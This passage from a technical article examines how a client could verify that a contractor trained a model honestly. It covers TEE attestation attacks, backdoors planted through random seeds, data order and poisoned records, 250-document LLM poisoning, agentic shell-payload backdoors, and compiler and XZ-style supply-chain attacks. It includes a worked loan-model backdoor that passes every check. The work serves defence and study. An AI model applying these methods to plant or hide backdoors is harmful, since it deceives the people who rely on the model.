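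The chip runs the training at close to normal speed as long as little data leaves the protected area. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 graphics processors. Protection slows training more when it runs on several processors, because they constantly exchange updates and have to encrypt them. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that training steps on four protected processors took 8 times as long on average and up to 41.6 times as long for some models. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell processors, which can encrypt the links between them directly, run almost as fast with protection as without.

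A trainer can use the protected hardware only for spot checks. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later recomputes a sample of them in protected hardware. The system made training 11% to 36% slower, and for a model with 14 billion weights it stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples.

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip's ability to keep its signing key secret from the person who owns the machine. In 2025, three groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access can defeat this protection cheaply:

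- *Battering RAM*, by Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues, used a $50 circuit board between the processor and its memory to redirect data. It broke the protection of Intel and AMD server chips with DDR4 memory.
- *WireTap*, by Alex Seto and colleagues, recorded the traffic between an Intel chip and its DDR4 memory and recovered the key that signs attestations.
- *TEE.fail*, by Jalen Chuang and colleagues, extended this to newer servers with DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. It recovered attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel machine, and the researchers showed that an attacker could also get around the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors.

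The last two attacks work because the chips' memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. Someone watching the connection can therefore see when a value repeats while the chip is signing, and work out the signing key from the pattern. With that key, a trainer could produce a validly signed attestation for a training run that never took place. Intel and AMD say their protections aren't designed to withstand such physical attacks.

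This is a serious problem for the bank, because Snoogle owns the machines and can open them. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, conclude that trusted hardware is suitable only where users can make assumptions about whoever operates it. The bank could require Snoogle to train in a data centre run by another company. It would then have to trust that company not to help Snoogle, and trust the chip's manufacturer to have designed it properly and kept its keys safe. With a cryptographic proof, the bank wouldn't have to trust either company, but the proof takes thousands of times as much computation.

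### A trainer hired for its expertise

Both methods check what the trainer did against a specification, so the limit that Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 applies to both. They suit a client who only rents computing power, but not one who also needs expertise.

Suppose the bank asks Snoogle for the best loan model it can build. Snoogle chooses the architecture, the training program and perhaps some extra data, then proves that it followed this plan. The plan could include an architecture with a signature check or a program that sets certain weights at the end, and the proof or attestation would still be valid. The bank can insist on reading the plan before training begins, but it hired Snoogle because it lacked the expertise to evaluate such a plan.

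## Who chooses the random numbers

A correct proof of training doesn't rule out a backdoor planted through the choice of random numbers. Even if the bank specifies the data, the program and the settings, Snoogle may have picked the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that asking to see the random numbers afterwards doesn't help against the Fourier backdoor. The bank already has those numbers, since they are weights in the model, but it can't tell them from honestly drawn ones, so it has to control where they come from.

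### The order of the examples

The result of gradient descent depends on the order of the data. In the earlier model, a single weight starts at 1 and moves by 0.05 times the slope. One example has *x* = 2 and the right answer 6, and another has *x* = 1 and the right answer 1. If the example with *x* = 2 comes first, the weight goes to 1.8 and then to 1.72. In the opposite order, it stays at 1 and then goes to 1.8.

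In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) used this effect to plant backdoors using only clean, correctly labelled images. The attacker puts a trigger on some images, gives them the label it wants, and computes how training on them would change the weights. It then searches random selections of ordinary images for a batch (a group of examples that the model processes in one step) that would change the weights in nearly the same way, and trains the model on that batch instead of the altered images. In the experiments, the attacker compared 300 selections each time.

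They tested this on VGG16, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10 photographs. One trigger was a flag-like pattern over the image. An attacker who could read the model's weights, as a dishonest trainer can, made this trigger work on 91% of test images on average, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Ordinary poisoning with altered images worked almost 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% after normal training. A second trigger, made of white lines, worked only 34% of the time, so the method depends heavily on the trigger.

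These backdoors need some training examples to repeat and others to be left out. A recipient could prevent that by requiring each example to appear exactly once per pass through the data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept to that rule and changed only the order, they damaged the models but planted no backdoors. Reordering whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to about 79%, and reordering individual images lowered it almost to the level of random guessing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers, cites a 2026 paper by Qixuan Jin and colleagues on optimising triggers for the backdoor version of the attack.

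### Rearranged starting weights

In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) attacked a network's starting weights by only rearranging them. Their method groups the negative weights of one layer so that half of its units have negative sums, which the ReLU sets to zero. In the next layer, it places the negative weights where they multiply the outputs that are still positive. That layer then outputs only zeros, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Shifting the second arrangement slightly leaves a few units active, so the network learns only a little.

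With this version, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from over 90% to about 50%. The attack plants no backdoor, but it shows that a trainer can do lasting damage without changing the overall distribution of the weights, so a histogram of them would look normal. But anyone who had the starting weights and averaged them row by row would notice. For a layer with 784 inputs, each row's average would be about 0.8 standard deviations above or below zero, about 22 times the usual variation.

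### Weak and compromised generators

An honest trainer may still use a bad source of random numbers. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined the random-number generators in widely used machine learning software. They found that Keras uses a fixed text string as its default seed, and that its TensorFlow version draws the seed from only a billion values. PyTorch falls back on the system clock on 32-bit Windows. If a clock counts microseconds and an attacker knows the ten-second window in which a program read it, only ten million seeds are possible.

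An attacker can also tamper with the generator, the software, or a library the software depends on. Prabhu and colleagues list earlier attacks of this kind. One planted backdoors through the random cropping and recolouring of training images, and another used a malicious generator to produce false robustness certificates from randomised smoothing. The second attack concerns recipients because they generate the smoothing noise themselves.

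Their defence, RNGGuard, finds the functions in PyTorch that use random numbers and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. With it, one pass of training took 22 seconds instead of 15. A stricter mode, which also runs statistical tests on the numbers, took 132 seconds. RNGGuard detected a tampered function that drew starting weights from the wrong distribution.

This protects an honest trainer from compromised software, but a dishonest trainer can switch it off. Its statistical tests also wouldn't expose the Fourier backdoor.

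### Taking the choice away from the trainer

Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies: the recipient supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it sampled them properly, or several servers generate them jointly.

In the simplest arrangement, the bank draws a 256-bit seed and sends it to Snoogle, which expands it into the starting weights and the data order. If Snoogle contributes any data or code, it should commit to them before it sees the seed, or it could tailor them to the starting weights. The bank also has to specify the generator, because PyTorch uses different algorithms on CPUs and GPUs, so the same seed gives different weights. A regulator who relies on the result must trust that the bank did not let Snoogle choose the seed.

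Joint coin flipping removes the need to trust any particular participant. Each one picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are published, the participants reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 wherever the number of ones is odd. If Snoogle picked 1011 and the bank 0110, the seed is 1101. One honest participant is enough to make the result random. But the last participant to reveal can work out the seed first and, if it dislikes the result, pretend that its computer has crashed. If the others then start again, it gets a second try, so the rules should treat a failure to reveal as a breach.

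A proof of proper sampling is harder to define. Snoogle can prove that the starting weights came from a committed seed through an agreed generator, but not that it drew the seed at random. Even so, having to commit to a short seed removes most of its freedom to choose the weights. The Fourier backdoor works only if practically every feature fits the key. About 2% of honestly sampled features fit a given key to within 0.01, so the chance that all 1,200 features in the network by Collins and colleagues fit is about one in 10<sup>2039</sup>.

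There are only about 10<sup>77</sup> 256-bit seeds, so almost certainly none of them produces such weights. Snoogle could choose the key after seeing the weights, but a network with 64 inputs, like theirs, has far too few possible keys to change this. The argument assumes that the generator's output behaves like true random numbers, so Snoogle must not design or select the generator.

### A seed computed from the data

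Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the training data, so that nobody else has to take part. Let *H* be a hash function, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*a*</sub> the examples, and *r* a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The small circle means joining strings end to end. The seed is

$$s=H\bigl(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_a)\circ r\bigr).$$

One public generator turns the seed *s* into the starting weights, and another turns it into the data order. The verifier can repeat both calculations using only the hashes of the examples. Changing one character in one example produces an unrelated seed, and therefore different starting weights, so Snoogle can't design examples to suit particular starting weights.

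Checking that training followed the prescribed order is harder. The statistical test Choi and colleagues propose shows only whether an example was used in the right segment of the run. Their segments were 1,000 steps long, and Snoogle could rearrange the data within a segment without detection unless the verifier replayed that segment. The rule as stated also covers only the starting weights and the data order, so the recipient would have to extend it to other random choices, such as how the program crops images.

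### What searching for a seed buys

Snoogle can also follow the rule exactly and try many seeds. The number *r*, which lets an honest trainer repeat an experiment with different seeds, allows about 4.3 billion. If Snoogle supplies the data, it can also make harmless changes to the dataset. Adding or omitting a space in each of forty places gives about a trillion versions, which combined with *r* give about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> seeds. Trying another version takes little computation if the trainer computes the seed with a Merkle tree, as Choi and colleagues suggest, because changing one example among a million then requires only about twenty new hashes.

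If an honest seed produces some outcome with probability *q*, the chance of finding it in *N* tries is

$$1-(1-q)^N\le Nq.$$

So a billion tries make an outcome at most a billion times as likely. How much that helps depends on how rare the outcome is and what each try costs:

- **A blocked layer.** By the formula that Grosse and colleagues give, the strongest version of their arrangement occurs by chance in a layer with ten inputs and ten units about once in 10<sup>29</sup> seeds. At a million seeds a second, finding one would take about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> years.
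- **A helpful data order.** Shumailov and colleagues report that most models picked up the trigger after three to five specially chosen batches. If four batches in fixed positions must each be as good as the best of 300 random ones, about one seed in 8.1 billion will do. Trying every value of *r* would give Snoogle a 41% chance of finding one. At a thousand seeds a second, this would take about 50 days.
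- **A favour for one applicant.** Suppose one honest training run in 1,000 produces a model that approves a particular borderline applicant. Snoogle would need about 1,000 complete runs on average. That takes less than an hour and a half if each run takes five seconds, but costs a billion dollars if each run costs a million. Snoogle would get no key that works for other applicants.

The estimate for the data order is rough because Snoogle would have to judge the batches with a stand-in for the nearly finished model. It still suggests that 32 bits give the trainer more freedom than an honest trainer needs.

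Choi and colleagues argue informally that no practical search will find a seed from which training ends close to a particular set of weights. The units in a 100-unit layer can be ordered in about 10<sup>158</sup> ways without changing the function the network computes, and training is equally likely to end in any of these orders. They acknowledge exceptions, such as linear models, which reach nearly the same weights from any starting point. The argument also concerns forging a history for weights that already exist, whereas a trainer who wants a backdoor would accept any weights that contain one.

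### Fixing the seed after the data

A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random number at regular intervals, would prevent this search. Suppose Snoogle sent the bank a commitment to its data, code and settings at noon. The seed would then be a hash of that commitment together with the number the beacon published at 12:10. Snoogle could still prepare a trillion versions of the dataset, but it would have to choose one before it knew which seed any of them would produce.

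Snoogle could still cheat by sending commitments to several banks and delivering the most convenient model to all of them, or by abandoning a run, blaming a hardware fault and committing again. Each new commitment gives it one more try, so the bank should keep a public record of commitments and count the restarts. An honest trainer who needs ten experiments could number them in advance and include the number in the hash. By the inequality above, ten experiments make any outcome at most ten times as likely, compared with 4.3 billion times under the rule with *r*.

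The beacon's operator also has to be honest, since an operator who told Snoogle the number in advance would make the search possible again. The bank can guard against this by committing to a random string of its own beforehand, revealing it after the beacon's number, and adding it to the hash. The rule by Choi and colleagues needs no operator and no record of when the trainer made its commitment, so it is easier to use for a model that many strangers will download.

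### Whether training erases a bad start

The Fourier backdoor survives training because training doesn't change the random layer. In most networks, gradient descent adjusts every layer, and the 2022 proofs don't show whether a backdoor in the starting weights would survive those adjustments.

When Grosse and colleagues rearranged the starting weights of fully connected networks more mildly, training either failed completely or reached normal accuracy after more passes through the data. Bad starting weights can therefore last through hundreds of passes, but these lasted by preventing the network from learning, which a backdoor must not do.

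A rough calculation suggests the Fourier key is fragile. Suppose the key has length 20 and training moves every weight in the first layer by a random amount, typically 1% of the weight's usual size. The products ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ then drift by about 0.2, and the trigger reverses the features with only about 45% of its original strength on average. If the weights typically move by 2.5% instead, less than 1% of the effect remains.

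But gradient descent changes a first-layer weight only if the corresponding input is non-zero in some training example. Suppose the images have a border that is always black, stored as zero, and the key alters only border pixels. Plain gradient descent would then never change the weights that the key depends on. The trigger would still reverse every feature in a Fourier network, however long training lasted and however much the other weights changed. The bank could block this backdoor by setting each image's border to black before giving it to the model. If a key alters inputs that vary in the training data, whether the backdoor survives depends on the data and the length of training, so a recipient is safer controlling the seed than relying on training to remove a backdoor.

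## Committing to the training data

Snoogle can plant a backdoor through its choice of training examples, even if a proof shows that it computed every update correctly and the seed came from a beacon after it had committed to its data and code. Suppose a few hundred examples contain an unusual phrase and are labelled "approve" regardless of the applicant's finances. Gradient descent then reduces the error by making the phrase count heavily towards approval. No other example contains the phrase, so nothing in the data counteracts this, and the model treats ordinary applications much as it would have without those examples. Since correct training on this data produces the backdoor, a proof of correct training doesn't protect the bank from it.

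### How many poisoned records it takes

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

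The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

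Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that makes a model insert an attacker's payload when someone asks for a shell command (an instruction to the operating system). The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. In one test, with a rare string as the trigger, after all later training the payload appeared 12.5% of the time in a model with 4 billion weights and 1.3% of the time in one with 0.6 billion. But 0.1% of Souly and colleagues' largest dataset would equal about 155,000 of their poisoned documents, so this result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for such a backdoor.

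Two other papers suggest caution about the number 250. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planting posts in public discussions to make a model favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depends on its size and on how far training has progressed.

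These doubts matter most to an outsider who plants text on the web and can't control what happens to the model afterwards. Snoogle runs every stage of training, so it can put its poisoned examples in the last one.

### What a commitment fixes

A Merkle root fixes the training records, so Snoogle can't later replace a suspicious record with a harmless one. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), a proposal from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, extends this to the whole training run. The trainer builds a Merkle tree from the architecture, the training method, the starting weights, the hashes of the data and the order in which the data is used, then signs the root. A verifier can replay the whole run, or check a cryptographic proof of every step, to confirm that the delivered model came from these records and no others.

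Berghoff points out that this guarantees only that the trainer used the stated data, not that the data is free of manipulation. The root also doesn't show whether the collection is complete. If Snoogle left out every repaid loan from one town, the model might learn to refuse applicants who live there. If a record names its source, the commitment fixes the name but doesn't show that the record came from that source.

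Ordinary data cleaning doesn't reliably remove poison either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared how much text survives standard filters in three published poisoned datasets and their clean counterparts. The survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poisoned text survived. One widely used quality classifier would have kept 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text, but only 11.2% of real English web pages. Training examples written by another model can also pass on that model's traits without containing anything suspicious.

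### Proving that a record was or wasn't used

A Merkle tree lets the trainer prove with little computation that a record is in the committed collection. If the trainer sorts the records by hash before building the tree, it can also prove that a record is absent. Suppose the hashes are three-digit numbers and a record's hash is 425. If the trainer shows that 412 and 437 are next to each other in the tree, 425 can't be between them. The verifier also needs proof that the whole tree is sorted, or the trainer could have put 425 somewhere else.

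A record's absence from the tree shows that training did not use it only if the trainer used nothing outside the tree. A verifier can confirm that training used a record by checking the one step in which it appeared, but confirming that training never used it requires evidence about every step. Liu and Sharma propose a signed log of updates that supports both checks.

A proof of absence also covers only exact copies of a record. If the training data contains the record with an added comma, the trainer can truthfully prove that the original is absent. Someone who wants to know whether the trainer used a photograph or an article also needs a test for similar records.

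A more basic problem is that the bank doesn't know which records to ask about. It would need to ask a general question, such as whether any unusual phrase occurs in at least 100 records that all have the label "approve". Snoogle would then have to either let the bank search the data itself or prove the answer without revealing the records.

### Audits of hidden data

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, present a system for this called ZkAudit. It works as follows:

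1. The trainer publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. A public source of random bits determines the order of the examples.
3. The trainer trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and proves every step of gradient descent. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
4. The auditor sends a function *F* of the data and the weights. The trainer computes *F* and publishes the result with a proof that it is correct for the committed data and weights.

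Anyone can check the proofs later. They reveal the architecture and the result of *F*, but otherwise keep the data and weights secret. The researchers tested the system on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving a training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. On three sets of images, the less precise arithmetic that the proofs require lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. They estimated the costs of whole training runs from cloud computing prices and gave these figures for audits:

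| Audit | What the trainer computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Whether any of 1,020 flower images resembles a rights holder's image | $108 |
| Censorship | How highly the model ranks an item, to within 5% or 1% | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the trainer alters the inputs and trains again | $8,456 |

The copyright audit compares features of the images instead of their hashes, so a small alteration wouldn't necessarily hide a copy. An audit of demographic disparities costs the same. By contrast, Liang and colleagues' proof of a stated loss leaves out the training data, so an auditor can't use it to ask about individual records.

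The bank could use ZkAudit to ask its question about unusual phrases. Snoogle should learn the question only after committing to the data, because otherwise it could use several phrases and keep each one below the limit of 100. But Snoogle also has to agree to answer, and it could reasonably refuse to compute a function that would reveal its records.

The function *F* could also be a detector for poisoned data. Such detectors often group examples by how the network processes them and look for groups that stand out. Berghoff considers these methods useful in some circumstances but unreliable against sophisticated attacks. ZkAudit would prove that Snoogle had run the detector correctly, but not that the detector had found all the poisoned data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that their system doesn't protect against data poisoning, and that an auditor needs separate evidence that the input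 data is valid.

### Proofs tied to a data policy

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) builds some rules about the data into the proof of training. Each leaf of the Merkle tree is a hash of an example together with its source, its licence, a hash of the program that prepared it, and tags such as "medical". A separate manifest lists the licences and preparation programs the trainer may use. It can also set quotas, such as a limit of 5% medical examples in each pass. The trainer commits to the data and the manifest before training, then proves that every batch came from the committed data and that the quotas held, without revealing which examples it chose.

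They report that proving a step took 17 to 31 seconds and checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. Liao and colleagues needed two to four minutes to prove an adapter step on a single example, so these much lower proving times need independent confirmation.

If the tags are true, a bank could use the policy to limit how much of the data comes from a source that it only half trusts. But in this scheme, the trainer writes the tags. Snoogle could invent a record and tag it as coming from an approved lender, and the proof would treat it like any other record from that lender. Quotas don't prevent small attacks either. One of the collections in the experiments contains 200,000 examples, so an attack that used 250 would make up only 0.125% of it.

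### A backdoored model with valid proofs

Suppose the bank hires Snoogle to fine-tune a language model that reads loan applications and recommends a decision. The bank specifies the program and the settings, and Snoogle supplies 100,000 past applications, labelled "approve" if the borrower repaid and "refuse" otherwise. Snoogle has invented 250 of them. In each of these, an applicant with poor finances wants the money for "resurfacing the east courtyard", and the label is "approve". The checks go as follows:

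- **Commitment.** Snoogle publishes the Merkle root at noon, and a beacon supplies the seed at 12:10. The bank confirms that Snoogle didn't change the data afterwards.
- **Training.** A proof covers every update and shows that Snoogle used only the committed records.
- **Inclusion.** The bank picks 100 records at random and gets each one with 17 hashes. Every path leads to the root.
- **Exclusion.** Snoogle proves that the collection contains none of the bank's own test records, so it can't have trained the model on the test.
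- **Policy.** Every record has an approved source and licence, and no source exceeds its quota.
- **Accuracy.** The model does well on the bank's test records, none of which mention a courtyard.

All of these results are correct, yet an applicant who writes the phrase is likely to get a loan. The number of poisoned records is realistic. Lelle's adapters needed only 25, and Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data makes little difference. The bank's sample of 100 has a 22% chance of including an invented record. If it did include one, an employee would see only a poor applicant who repaid a loan, which sometimes happens.

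The bank could avoid this by supplying all the records and computing the root itself. The proof would then show that Snoogle had added no records. The bank would still have to trust everyone who could have put records into its files. It may also have hired Snoogle partly because it didn't have enough data.

### Where the records come from

If Snoogle has to supply the data, the bank can ask for evidence of its source. The original lender could sign each application together with its outcome, which would stop Snoogle from inventing records or changing labels, but few organisations sign their records this way. Allen and colleagues describe an alternative called an oracle, which lets a person forward data from a website with proof that it came from there. A patient could use one to send a hospital record to a company that trains a diagnostic model, without the hospital having to change its website.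 For images and video, the C2PA standard lets cameras and editing tools attach signed statements about a file's origin and edits.

A signature or an oracle shows where data came from, not that it is true or harmless. As Allen and colleagues note, a trusted social media site can contain posts that strangers wrote to manipulate a model. Snoogle could similarly pay 250 creditworthy people to borrow small amounts for "resurfacing the east courtyard" and repay them. The lender would sign 250 genuine records with correct labels. This attack would cost more and might fail, because the borrowers' good finances would also explain the approvals, so the model might give the phrase little weight. Allen and colleagues leave open how much authenticated sources limit poisoning in practice.

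Data from the web can also change after someone has selected it. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each trainer downloads the pictures separately. If a domain on the list expires, someone else can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. If the list includes a hash of each file, trainers can detect and discard changed files, though they also lose pictures that a site has only resized. The hash doesn't help if the file was already malicious when the publisher compiled the list. According to research from 2023 that Souly and colleagues cite, an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical dataset for language models. That share of Dolma is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-weight model.

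The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure, but much less than a commitment provides. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, mainly so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the main datasets and, if they collected data from the web, the top 10% of domains by volume. A small website with 250 poisoned documents would probably not appear. The provider also writes the summary itself, and no hash ties it to the records or to the finished model.

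*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes moving data collection from commercial developers to a national public trust. The trust would gather training data from the web and from paid annotators, license it for a share of revenue, and check that developers who claim to use its data use nothing else. The proposal is meant to give the public more power over AI and a share of the profits, but it would also make it harder for a trainer to add poisoned records of its own. The trust would still collect text that anyone can write, so it could miss a poisoned document and pass it on to every developer who licensed the collection.

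## The compiler backdoor and reproducible builds

Even with clean data and an honest choice of random numbers, the software that trains or runs a model can add a backdoor. Programmers have known about a version of this problem since the 1970s. They write source code, which other people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions the computer runs. Hardly anyone can read a binary, so reviewers normally check the source and assume that the binary matches it.

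### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why that assumption can fail. He began with programs that print an exact copy of their own source code. Such a program can include any amount of extra material and will print that too.

He then showed that a compiler binary can contain information that is no longer in its source. The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose programmers want it to accept "\v" as a name for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The old compiler doesn't recognize "\v", so they first write the number 11 into the source and compile it. The new binary accepts "\v", so they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". After that, the number appears nowhere in the source, but each binary compiles it into the next.

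Thompson changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled "login", the program that checks Unix passwords, it added code that also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second change that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. He compiled this source once, installed the binary and deleted both changes from the source. The source code of the compiler and of "login" was then clean, but every new compiler still contained the changes and every new "login" still accepted his password.

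Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they don't trust. In *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Bruce Schneier writes that Thompson tried the attack on a real victim, who never noticed. The victim ran the binaries through a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, but the compiler had tampered with the disassembler too.

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report that he could no longer identify. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described it in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), a study of the Multics operating system. Recompiling a program removes a backdoor that exists only in its binary. Karger and Schell pointed out that a backdoor in the compiler could put it back, even if someone recompiled the entire system.

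### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a way to detect this attack. Suppose the bank has a C compiler, A, and wants to know whether it matches its published source code, S. The bank also needs a second C compiler, B, preferably from an unrelated developer. The test has four steps:

1. The bank compiles S with A and checks that the result is identical to A. An infected compiler passes this step too, because it reinserts its changes.
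2. It compiles S with B. The result, C, is a working compiler. Its instructions differ from A's because B translates code in its own way, but C should do exactly what S prescribes.
3. It compiles S again, this time with C, and gets D.
4. It compares D with A bit for bit.

If A has no backdoor, A and C are two translations of the same program, so they give the same output for the same input. Compiling S with A gave A, and compiling S with C gave D, so A and D should be identical. If A contains Thompson's changes, D lacks them, so the two differ.

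Wheeler's test allows B to have bugs or even contain malicious code, as long as B compiles S correctly and has no hidden change that affects the test. An attacker would therefore have to infect both compilers in matching ways. The compiler must also be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. An ordinary defect can cause a mismatch, so a mismatch does not prove an attack. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so if S openly contains a backdoor, A and D will both have it.

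Wheeler's 2009 doctoral work, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, added a formal proof and demonstrations on three compilers, including GCC, which compiles much of the world's free software. Gadi Evron (2009) objected on a mailing list that the chain of trust extends beyond the compiler and that people eventually have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that a tester can extend the test by counting many other components as part of the "compiler". The tester still has to run the test on some machine, however.

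### Rebuilding a release from source

Most users download binaries instead of compiling programs themselves. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and check that the result is identical to the released binary. As Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, developers first have to remove accidental differences, such as the build time or folder names. They also record the rest of the build environment, including the compiler version. Debian, a large Linux distribution, tests this by building each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In one recent release, over 96% of its packages came out identical.

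If everyone rebuilds with the same infected compiler, however, everyone gets the same infected binary. Bootstrapping deals with this by starting from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a full compiler. In 2023, the GNU Guix project announced that it could build its software collection from a 357-byte program that does little more than turn pairs of typed digits into bytes. The build still needs a working operating system.

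Rebuilding also depends on having the right source. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers.

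Jia Tan split the attack between the public code repository and the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions compile. The repository contained the malicious code, hidden in files that looked like damaged data for testing the program. One altered build script, added only to the archives, extracted it. Rebuilding from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the script, but such archives normally contain some files that the repository lacks. The backdoor accepted only commands signed with the attacker's secret key, much like the signature backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues.

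### Weights as the binary

In a trained model, the weights correspond to the binary, and the training data, code, settings and seed correspond to the source. If training is exactly repeatable, an auditor can rebuild the model and compare hashes. Srivastava and colleagues made training exactly repeatable for two small networks, but they used the same training software on every machine, so a backdoor in that software would have appeared in every copy. An equivalent of Wheeler's test would repeat the training with independently written software that rounds every number in the same way.

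Wheeler's test works even if the second compiler produces quite different instructions, because the first compilation only has to produce a compiler that behaves correctly. Training has no such intermediate step, and when rounding makes two honest runs differ, no specification defines which result is right.

The bank learns less about a model than about a program, even from an exact match. A reviewer can read code and work out what it does, but the effect of a training record depends on all the other records, so each of Snoogle's courtyard loans looks harmless by itself. The XZ attacker exploited the same difficulty by hiding code in test data, which nobody could review line by line.

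Quantisation is closer to an ordinary software build. It stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so that a language model fits on a personal computer. Often someone other than the model's developer does this. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face and found that an outsider could not reproduce the files in any of them from the recorded information. This was because none recorded the full build environment, and the file format has no field for it.

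Some of the files could still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed most of the other details. The published instructions alone reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision of each part of the network. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. Using a single rounding setting everywhere made the results identical on all the platforms they tested and barely affected the quality of the model.

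A verifier who can't reproduce a model exactly has to accept small differences. Liu and Tsai found that ordinary variation between machines could hide scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a model with 7 billion. A targeted change evaded their statistical test altogether.

Exact reproduction doesn't protect the bank from a dishonest developer either. The developer can choose weights that behave normally at full precision but form a backdoor once someone quantises them. Anyone who does this correctly gets the same backdoored file, so the check succeeds.

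### Signed models

Model signing is easier to introduce than exact rebuilding. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, computes a hash of a file, signs it and records the signature in a public log. The signature is tied to an online identity, such as a company account. A related standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, covers the hashes of all files in a model's folder. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue this way, but operators have to set up the signature check themselves when they load a model.

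*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that many publishers sign a model's weights but not its templates, which add text around a user's prompt. An attacker who changes a template can change the model's behaviour while the signature on the weights remains valid. Signing the whole release and checking the signature before every use prevents this.

A complete signature still shows only who released the files. If Snoogle signs a backdoored model, the signature is valid. A quantiser can also sign its own file, but this doesn't show that the file came from the developer's weights. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend signing a list of everything that went into the file, so that others can repeat the work. SLSA, a framework for software provenance, has a similar aim. Its records list the builder, the instructions, the settings and the hashes of other software used, according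 to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). An auditor can use such a record to rebuild the file, but until someone does, the bank has to trust whoever signed the record.

### Compilers for neural networks

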